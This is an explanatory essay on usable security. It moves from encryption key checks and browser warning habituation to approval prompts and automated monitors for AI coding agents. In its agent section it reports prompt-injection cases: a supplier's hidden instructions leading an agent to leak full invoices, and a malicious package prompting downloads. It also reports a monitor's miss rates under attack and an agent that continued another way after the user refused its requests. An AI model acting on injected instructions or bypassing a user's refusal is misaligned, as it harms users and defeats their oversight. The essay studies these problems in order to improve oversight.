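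Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Is that you, Alice?*, tested whether a little instruction would help. They asked pairs of friends to send a credit card number over WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger, after making sure that they were talking to each other and that nobody else could read their messages. The twelve pairs who received no instruction about keys completed the key check 14% of the time. Instead, they made video calls or asked questions that only the friend could answer. These methods guard against someone pretending to be the friend, but not against Mallory, who can pass the questions on to the real friend and send back the answers.

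Another 24 pairs first read six short slides telling them to make sure they saw the same key as their friend. Their success rate was 79%. But many sent the key through the conversation they were trying to check, where an attacker might be able to change it. The right-hand column below counts only the methods Vaziripour and colleagues class as secure. It gives a maximum because some pairs used several methods.

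| App | Pairs that completed the check | Pairs that used a secure method |
|---|---|---|
| Viber | 23 of 24 | 23 |
| WhatsApp | 19 of 24 | 13 at most |
| Facebook Messenger | 15 of 24 | 8 at most |

By the stricter count, the success rate falls from 79% to at most 61%. The slides gave people a rule but didn't explain why they should share the number by another route. Viber made it difficult to use the same route, because it showed the number only during a voice call between the two people. Designers can sometimes remove a wrong option like this instead of teaching everyone to avoid it. But nobody attacked the conversations in this study, so it measured how often people completed the check, not how often they would have caught a swapped key.

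The check also took a long time, about three minutes to find and another eight to complete. Some participants read out half of the number and called it "good enough", and some listeners stopped paying attention once the first few digits had matched. If Mallory knows that people compare only the first six digits, he needs to generate about a million keys, on average, to find one that passes, which a computer can do easily. Against such an attacker, the formula's q is no longer close to 0, so people who take this shortcut can be unsafe even if they make no mistakes in carrying it out.

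Other formats may help. In an earlier study that Vaziripour and colleagues summarise, Dechand and colleagues found that people resisted attacks better when fingerprints were written as sentences instead of digits or letters, although they trusted the sentences less. Tan and colleagues found that pictures were quick to compare but easier to fake. When Assal and colleagues studied the app ChatSecure with 20 participants, 20% succeeded with fingerprints, 30% by scanning a code and 85% with a secret that the two people shared. Using a shared secret was much closer to how Vaziripour and colleagues' participants tried to identify their friends when nobody had told them about keys.

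### Prompting people or informing them

In a follow-up study, *Action Needed!* (2018), Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues added prompts to Signal and simplified the check. Thirty pairs took part, without training but with a small bonus for secure behaviour. With the new design, 90% of participants found and completed the check, compared with 30% for the original. Many were still unsure what the check was for. Like Chrome's redesigned warning, the new design increased adherence much more than comprehension.

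Wu, Gatrell and colleagues (2019), in *Something isn't secure, but I'm not sure how that translates*, tried instead to help users understand the check. They renamed it a "privacy check", explained how much time and effort it would take, and let people decline. Among participants who saw the check, the share who could correctly explain its purpose rose from 16% to 50%. The share of pairs who completed the check also rose, from five of 45 in the original app to six of 15 in the new one.

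The participants were sharing photographs of an imaginary holiday, and many of those who skipped the check said that the conversation wasn't sensitive. Their choice was reasonable, since most key changes happen because someone has reinstalled the app. For this reason, Wu and colleagues do not treat skipping the check as a failure. Their result is hard to compare with the 90% in the earlier study, because the earlier participants were offered a reward for completing the check.

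The new design also had a serious fault. Wu and colleagues were simulating an attack, so the numbers did not match, but in three more pairs one person tapped "Match" without comparing them, either by accident or because they thought the button would start an automatic comparison. The app then reported that the check had succeeded, and the person told their partner there was no need to continue. Three of the nine pairs that used the check therefore accepted numbers that did not match. An app could prevent this by having each person type in a few of the other's digits, though this would make the check even slower.

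### Letting the software handle the keys

One response to all these failures is that users shouldn't have to operate the system at all. Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes*, tested this with Private WebMail, a tool that manages keys automatically inside Gmail. Users only have to start it and switch on encryption for a message. The team compared an automatic version, which encrypted and sent the message with a single click, with a manual one, in which people clicked to encrypt, saw the scrambled text, and clicked again to send. They thought seeing the encryption happen might help people understand it and avoid mistakes.

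Participants did about equally well with the automatic and manual versions. The 51 participants found both easy to use, and 85% of those with the automatic version correctly identified who could read an encrypted message, compared with 83% of those with the manual one. In 306 tasks, participants sent sensitive information unencrypted only six times, and three of those mistakes came from people who had not started the tool and so had not yet seen either version. The study could have missed a moderate difference between the versions, since the team calculated that detecting a 10% difference in understanding or mistakes would take 774 participants. But the contrast with Mailvelope is large. Once people no longer had to deal with keys, most could send encrypted email and say what the encryption did for them, though short tutorials probably helped too.

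The designers also added a message, lasting 1.5 seconds for each recipient, to tell users that encryption was under way. Encryption in an earlier version was so fast that users doubted anything was happening. A message like this can reassure people whether or not the encryption works, so users' confidence is a poor measure of their safety. The study did not test whether participants could resist an attack.

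Messaging apps went further and made encryption the default. WhatsApp did this in 2016 for more than a billion people, who had to learn nothing. It used the protocol developed for Signal, which *Crypto Wars in Secure Messaging*, by Giustolisi, Lenzini and colleagues, describes as the de facto standard. The software now makes keys, exchanges them and chooses the right one to encrypt with, the tasks that defeated most of Whitten and Tygar's participants. This automation also protects people from anyone who only listens in.

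It did not solve the problem of confirming whose key it is. Someone who never compares fingerprints is trusting the company's server to hand out the right keys, unless software can check them in another way, such as against a public log. At the time of Schröder and colleagues' study, WhatsApp left its warnings about changed keys off by default. This trust seems reasonable for most people. Wu and colleagues told their participants that nobody had ever reported an attack with false keys on Signal in the wild. Attacks may have gone unnoticed, though, because comparing fingerprints is the main way to detect them and few people do it. A journalist whose sources could go to prison still has good reason to compare them.

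### What carries over to reviewing AI output

Comparing two key fingerprints only requires seeing whether they match, whereas reviewing an AI system's work often takes judgement. Most of the problems that made encryption hard to use still apply to AI oversight, but more to some kinds of overseer than others.

The lack of feedback applies most directly to checking AI work. Thirteen of Schröder and colleagues' students finished the task wrongly believing that they had verified Bob, and someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI system is usually just as unaware of the mistake. Software can't easily provide the missing feedback, because only the user knows what they want. A program can detect that a folder contains photographs, but not whether its owner still wants them. Some errors are obvious, though, as when a program crashes as soon as someone runs it.

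The unmotivated user property applies to many people who use AI agents. Someone who asks an agent to tidy their desktop wants a tidy desktop, and each request for approval delays that. The property applies less to paid raters, because checking is their main task, although they may still hurry.

The barn door property applies to only some of the things AI systems do. If an agent emails a confidential file to the wrong person, the exposure can't be undone. But a draft does no harm until someone uses it, and an agent can move files to the Trash instead of deleting them. Designers of AI agents can therefore often give people a chance to undo a mistake, but not once an attacker may have read a secret.

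The weakest link property holds when a single error is enough to cause serious harm. One security hole can expose a whole website, while a summary with one wrong date may still be useful. In encryption, an attacker looks for the user's one mistake. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that training concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them, an AI system could have a similar effect without being hostile.

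The problem of abstraction applies least to checking AI work, because a reviewer usually judges one particular answer or action, and a designer can often show what it would affect. It does apply when people set general rules for an agent, such as which folders it may change without asking. They have to predict what those rules will allow in new situations, like someone setting access rules for a computer network.

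## Browser warnings: repetition, attention and design

Websites have the same problem as messaging apps, because someone who controls the network can hand out a false key. Browsers deal with it through certificates. A certificate is a file in which a certificate authority, an organisation the browser already trusts, confirms that a public key belongs to a particular website. The browser checks the certificate whenever it opens a secure connection, so nobody has to compare fingerprints. The user has to decide something only when the check fails. The browser then stops, shows a warning, and lets the user leave or carry on.

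A failed certificate check means that the browser can't confirm who is at the other end. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi network might be reading the traffic, but the cause is usually harmless. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings appeared because the browser didn't trust the certificate's issuer, for example because the site's owner had signed the certificate personally. Another 25% appeared because the name on the certificate didn't match the site's address, and 17.6% because the certificate had expired. Badly configured servers and the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks cause many of these errors. The browser usually can't distinguish them from an attack, so it leaves the decision to the user, who typically knows little about certificates.

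### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

People might ignore browser warnings if nearly all of them are false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker interferes with one secure connection in a million, one harmless connection in a thousand has a faulty certificate, and the browser always warns about both. A million connections would then produce one real warning and about 1,000 false ones, even though the browser classified about 99.9% of the connections correctly.

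Now suppose that a victim needs ten hours to recover from a successful attack, while a user who leaves the page needs two minutes to find the same information elsewhere. Ignoring a warning loses the user 36 seconds on average, so it is the better choice. If the browser's makers could remove nine in ten of the false alarms, about one warning in 101 would be real. Ignoring one would then lose the user about six minutes on average, so leaving would become the better choice without the user having learned anything. The best response also depends on who the user is, and a dissident who could go to prison should leave the page in either case.

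Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that everyone spends time following security advice, usually every day, but only the few people who would otherwise have become victims benefit. In his example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is 0.98 seconds per user per day, so advice that takes longer than that to follow each day takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly. Herley concludes that users are rational to reject such advice. He found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm, and treats all certificate errors as false alarms "to a good approximation".

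This was a fair description of most people's experience, but it understates what the warnings do. Herley notes that fraudulent sites mostly did without certificates, since attackers would rather have no certificate than risk a warning. If so, the warnings closed off one method of attack, but they would stop doing so if attackers knew that everyone clicked through. Warnings also appeared during real attacks that came to light later. Felt and colleagues mention that Syrian internet users saw certificate warnings when the country's telecom ministry allegedly attacked Facebook users, and that warnings alerted Chinese users to attacks on Google and GitHub. An average over all users is a poor guide to how much warnings matter to people under attack.

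### From the laboratory to the field

Early experiments suggested that people ignored most browser warnings. In 2009 Sunshine and colleagues showed certificate warnings to 100 participants who were looking up information on the websites of their bank and a university library. According to Akhawe and Felt's summary, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through the warning on the bank's site, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, which made it harder to continue. The rates for the library were between 5 and 10 percentage points higher. Sunshine and colleagues also surveyed 409 people, and fewer than half said they would continue after such a warning, so people's predictions were a poor guide to what participants did in the laboratory.

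But the laboratory may have made people careless. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40% of their participants said the setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

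Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by measuring what people did on their own computers. They collected anonymised reports on 25.4 million warnings from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share data. The reports covered warnings about certificates, malware and phishing, where a fake site tries to steal people's passwords. The table shows how often people clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
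|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Akhawe and Felt conclude that warnings can work, and that security experts should stop assuming that users will ignore them. Their results also fit Herley's argument. Most people obeyed malware and phishing warnings, which are rarely wrong, and were more likely to ignore certificate warnings, which are often wrong.

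Chrome's users ignored certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox's, a gap that false alarms can't easily explain. Part of it comes from how the warnings were counted. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who left one faulty site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked people from continuing to some important sites, and the study left those warnings out. That omission could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. When Google later ran a version of Firefox's warning inside Chrome, the share of people who heeded it rose to 44%, and the researchers attributed a third to a half of the gap to design.

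Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. Users of Chrome's daily test version, which is meant for advanced users, clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for users of the standard version. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. This pattern suggests that knowing more about computers can make people too confident that a warning doesn't apply to them, but it did not hold for every warning, and Akhawe and Felt only assumed that these groups were more skilled.

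People can also misjudge warnings that are nearly always right. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues studied 3.9 million of Chrome's malware warnings in early 2014. People ignored 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about sites that were new to them. In a separate survey, participants said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They didn't seem to realise that attackers can break into a reputable site and use it to spread malware. This systematic error counts against Herley's view that users understand the risks better than experts do.

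### A redesign that changed behaviour but not understanding

When Felt and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, they wanted users to understand that the threat comes from someone on the network, not from the website; that the data at risk is their data on that site; and that a warning on a well-run site, such as a bank's, is less likely to be a false alarm.

The old warning said that the server had presented a certificate from an entity that the computer's operating system did not trust. The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and had a single sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. A standard readability formula put the new text at about a sixth-grade level and the old text at an eleventh-grade level.

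Felt and colleagues compared this text with four browsers' existing texts in a survey that drew 7,537 responses. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over an answer about malware, compared with 37.7% with Chrome's old text. The new text did best of the five, but random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

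Respondents also answered a question about what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. Only 18% picked bank statements, the same share as with the old text, and 65% picked "All of the above", which included the documents on their own computer. On the third point, people rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site with either text. Felt and colleagues take this as a sign that people can reason about false alarms. But people may simply expect hackers to be more interested in bank accounts than in films.

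The new text had to be short and simple enough for people to read, which made it hard to explain a network attack. Felt and colleagues suggest that a longer or more technical text might have taught people more. However, Akhawe and Felt had found that people opened Chrome's extra explanation in only 1.6% of certificate warnings, so perhaps few people want to learn when a warning appears.

The redesign also changed how the warning looked. The button for leaving was bright blue, while the link for continuing was plain grey and appeared only after a click on "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, which means using visual cues to promote the choice the designer recommends. Even someone who doesn't read the text should be able to see which choice is recommended. To separate the effect of the words from that of the design, they showed four versions of the warning to users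 of Chrome's test releases.

| Text | Design | Sample | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3% |

The new wording alone raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points, although that version also had a slightly larger button for continuing, which may have hidden a small effect. The new design added another 26 points. Adherence rose from 37% to 62% when Google released the grey version to everyone, and it was still 61% several months later. Each figure is based on at least 20 million warnings. Most of the change in behaviour came without any change in understanding.

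Higher adherence does not necessarily mean better judgement, though. Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so they don't know whether people became better at recognising attacks. A warning that frightened everyone away, even from harmless sites, would have 100% adherence. The redesign probably reduced false acceptance and increased false rejection, but the adherence rate does not separate the two effects. Akhawe and Felt argue that users should heed every warning and browser makers should remove the false alarms. This is sensible, because browser makers have far more information about false alarms than any one user does.

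Opinionated design protects users only if the designer knows which choice is safe. Google didn't know whether any particular certificate warning was a false alarm, but it knew that leaving a page seldom does much harm. Many decisions about AI output have no similarly safe option. If an AI system recommends a dose of medicine, a doctor may harm the patient by accepting a wrong dose or by rejecting the right one. A designer who doesn't know whether the dose is right has no reason to make either button more prominent. Designers can also use the technique to serve other interests, as on the many websites that make "Accept all" the most prominent button on their cookie notice.

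### Why repeated warnings lose their effect

The 2013 data already suggested that repetition matters. Of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warnings, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Users clicked through warnings about the most common error, an untrusted issuer, 81.8% of the time, and through warnings about expired certificates 57.4% of the time. They also dealt with the most common error faster. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue, but people may instead have learned that the error was usually harmless.

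Habituation is a different process, in which people respond less to a warning as it repeats, without having to draw any conclusion about it. When someone first sees an image, the brain forms a model of it and automatically compares later images with this model. It responds less to images that match, and each repetition strengthens the model. The model fades during a break, so some of the response returns. The response also picks up if the image changes, because it no longer matches the model. Habituation saves effort on things that have turned out not to matter, and researchers have found it in organisms ranging from single cells to humans.

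Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), used brain scans to look for habituation in people viewing security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling after that. But they looked at a single session, so they couldn't tell whether attention recovers overnight.

In Vance, Kirwan and colleagues' *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), 15 people aged 19 to 29 lay in a scanner for half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Every picture appeared for three seconds, and participants rated how serious each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the rest were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed between showings with the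 use of a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggling movement or a zoom.

An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The average fell about 19%, from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Participants recovered about 0.37 fixations overnight, roughly half of what they lost over a day's four showings. The brain scans showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but none that was significant on the fifth.

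Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline in attention. Within a session, the number of fixations fell by about 0.31 with each repetition of an unchanging warning and by about 0.20 with each repetition of a changing one. The advantage lasted all week, although the four variations soon became familiar too. Attention did not recover more overnight for the changing warnings than for the unchanging ones.

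Fifteen people are enough to detect an effect this large, but the experiment was very unlike ordinary computer use. Participants weren't trying to get anything done, and overlooking a warning had no consequences. Looking less at a familiar picture isn't necessarily a mistake, since people can recognise it without reading it again, but they may also stop noticing when its content changes. In an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, participants saw the same message many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately.

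Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), added a field experiment that measured what people did. For three weeks, participants installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day about the permissions the apps requested. Adherence fell substantially over that time, but it fell much more slowly among people whose warnings changed in appearance, and theirs was still high at the end. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary of the research by the BYU Marriott School of Business, puts the benefit of changing the warnings at "20 percent more of the time".

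Adherence to Chrome's redesigned warning, by contrast, hardly fell over several months. A likely reason is that most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month. If so, designers who want people to keep paying attention should first reduce the number of warnings, which is harder for AI agents that ask for approval many times a day. Varying the appearance of frequent false alarms would only make people spend more time on them. Vance and colleagues recommend removing routine alerts and saving warnings whose appearance changes for important messages.

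Showing people fewer security warnings may not be enough if they also habituate to notifications that look similar. *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, by Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues, examines whether habituation to everyday notifications carries over to rare security warnings. Neurobiologists know this process, called generalisation, from other kinds of stimuli. If it applies here, a security warning could be less effective even the first time someone sees it, because it looks like a message about a software update.

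Habituation also weakens the guarantees from Zhang and colleagues' error formula. If repetition lowers a reviewer's execution reliability from 90% to 50%, keeping false acceptance to 5% when q is 0.5 requires 11 passed checks instead of six. The extra checks add more repetition, which may reduce reliability further. A reviewer who needs more checks because of habituation may do better to stop and continue the next day.

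### What browsers changed

Browser makers have since taken many of these decisions away from users. Chrome now detects some harmless causes of certificate errors, such as a Wi-Fi login page or a wrong clock on the user's computer, and shows a message about the actual problem. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, has offered free certificates since 2015, so site owners have less reason to sign their own. Both changes reduce false alarms, so the remaining warnings are more likely to indicate a real problem.

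For some sites, browsers removed the option to continue past a certificate warning. A website can tell browsers to accept only secure connections, and the browser then blocks the page if the certificate check fails. Chrome also had a built-in list of such sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. By 2013, users could not bypass 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. Blocking the page works well for sites whose owners can be expected to keep their certificates in order, because a failed check there is much more likely to be an attack.

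Google considered blocking every site on its malware list too, since those warnings are so rarely wrong. According to Almuhimedi and colleagues, it did not because a determined user might switch off the protection altogether, or open the site in another browser that gave no warning. The worry was realistic, as some participants in Sunshine and colleagues' study had asked to change browsers when Firefox 3 made it too complicated to continue.

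Browsers also dropped the padlock, the icon in the address bar that marked a secure connection. It worked only if people noticed when it was missing, and they rarely did. In one eye-tracking study that Akhawe and Felt describe, none of the 16 participants looked at it while browsing normally. Herley cites research in which people took a picture of a padlock inside a web page as proof that the page was secure. A real padlock showed only that the connection was encrypted, and a phishing site can have a valid certificate. In 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon. Chrome still labels unencrypted pages "Not secure", so users no longer have to notice that something is missing.

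## Approving the actions of AI agents

Most interruptions from an AI agent are approval prompts, which are requests that the user allow or refuse one action before it runs. Unlike browser warnings, these prompts appear whenever an action needs permission, whether or not anything is wrong. Most of the evidence about them comes from coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer. Developers can read commands that mean nothing to most people, so a prompt that fails for them is unlikely to work for non-experts.

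### What a prompt leaves out

A coding agent's approval prompt typically shows the command that the agent proposes to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks, or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

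A short command can hide a large effect. One approval prompt was for "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code is in the file setup.py. The command "cargo build" turns source code into a working program, but if the project uses a malicious outside package, it can also read the user's secret login key and change the computer's settings. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't reveal the danger, because the harmful code isn't shown there.

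Users' review of the agent's actions played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for them to decide; some reports fall in both groups. Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts lead people to allow everything. This is plausible, but people rarely publish a report when they avoid losing files because of a prompt, so the reports can't show how often prompts work.

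Even a full description of an action may not give a user enough information to decide whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see what is wrong.

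Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
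| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in plain words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the effect in plain words may have helped further, but the difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either design. The volunteers had more reason to be alert than a real user, because half the requests were harmful.

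### One dangerous command each

Anthropic based its switch to automated approval on a test, published in August 2026, in which harmful requests were much rarer. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a language model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

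Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed the same. Habituation is the obvious explanation, but differences between the testers could also explain the drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who clicked without reading may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

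More reviewers could in theory make up for such a low rate. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and they err independently, the probability that all n miss a given dangerous command is 0.864^n, which falls below 5% with 21 reviewers. If each catches only 5%, the probability is 0.95^n, and it takes 59 reviewers to bring it below 5%.

Real reviewers share gaps in their knowledge, though, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If everyone found the same 13.6% of the commands alarming and the rest routine, 21 testers would catch no more than one tester would.

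Anthropic's figures also show how far the testers' errors overlapped with auto mode's.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of these if their errors had been independent of auto mode's, but they caught six. The commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too. Having a tester review the commands auto mode allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

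The 13.6% rate may not hold for people in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and gains if customers let its agents work for longer without interruption. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and people in the laboratory studies of browser warnings were more careless when they had less to lose. Anthropic's text calls the participants "professional testers", while a chart reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog calls them "paid developers", so it is unclear how many could read the commands. But even if people caught three times as many such commands when their own files were at risk, they would still miss more than half.

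The comparison also leaves out how often harmless actions are blocked. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier figures from Anthropic showing that auto mode, in real use, blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, auto mode would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in every 100,000, along with about 400 harmless ones. That number of mistaken blocks seems tolerable, since Anthropic says a blocked agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user.

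Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion as its experiment, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, auto mode missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

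Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. He describes a malicious package that instructs the agent to download files before running the tests. The download command would look like ordinary setup to a person, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it.

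An automated check can also lack information it needs. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), Claude Code's checker reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not what those commands return. The paper uses Ji and colleagues' set of 128 tasks, which make clear what the user wants but not which files or services the agent may touch. Checkers did better with an explicit statement of what the user had authorised. Often only the user can supply that information.

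### Refusing a plan and refusing a command

Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests to approve a single action and 39% of requests to approve a plan. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

One explanation is that plans are easier to understand. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, whereas a command shows one step of it in code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for permission, finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. Most permission prompts in real products instead show a raw command on a single line.

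The other explanation is that people refuse plans because they want something different. A developer may reject a safe plan because it uses the wrong tool or does more than they asked for. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, since the agent hasn't done the work yet. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

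The second explanation probably accounts for much of the gap, although both may be true. Refusal rates alone can't show how well people detect danger, because most commands are safe and people should approve them. A better test would hide a dangerous step in a plan and count how many people refused it, as Anthropic did with single commands. Even a well-chosen plan doesn't guarantee safe actions, since the agent may depart from it. But plans let non-experts judge whether the proposed work matches what they want, which is what they know best.

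### Does scrutiny fall with experience?

Developers also check the code that agents write. On GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software, an agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, with 11,429 reviews in total over seven months.

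Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. The increase was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenths, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yu and colleagues think the most likely cause is habituation under a growing workload.

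The main rival explanation is that the agents' code improved, which would have made approving more of it reasonable. The agents did receive updates during the study. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by estimating the effects of experience and calendar date for each reviewer. Experience predicted approval, while the date had little effect. But a reviewer's experience grows with time, and half the reviewers did about 17 reviews or fewer, so these estimates are fragile. Developers may also learn to give agents clearer instructions and more suitable tasks, which would improve the code as the reviewer gained experience.

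Approvals of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. This doesn't distinguish habituation from better code, since either would raise approvals for agents alone. The pull requests did not get smaller either, although a change of the same size can be much easier to review.

Yu and colleagues' main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most. They argue that reviewers who had merely gained trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely. This argument is weak, because reviewers often comment to point out problems, and better code has fewer problems. The median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes waiting time, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

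Yu and colleagues did not measure how many faults the reviewers let through, so their results fit justified trust about as well as habituation. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence that reviewers get worse, because everyone faced a command that was known to be dangerous.

### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

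They also said they were more careful with riskier requests. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to save attention, but it works only if the prompt makes the risk clear. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than make changes. Reading can still do permanent harm if the agent sees a password and sends it to someone else.

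Refusing a request may also achieve less than the user expects. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. They also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people approve things when they are tired or in a hurry.

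In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who said they reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving actions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

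Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often developers used agents and how long they had been using them. Developers who give agents more freedom may come across more incidents, and approving a familiar action without close review can be reasonable, so the gap doesn't show that knowing about the dangers makes people careless.

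Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without proper scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that careful people are more likely to read diffs, but the suggestion is consistent with Hossain and colleagues' experiment, in which people approved fewer harmful requests when they could see more.

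### Rules that people write in advance

Users could decide beforehand what an agent may do, instead of judging every action. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

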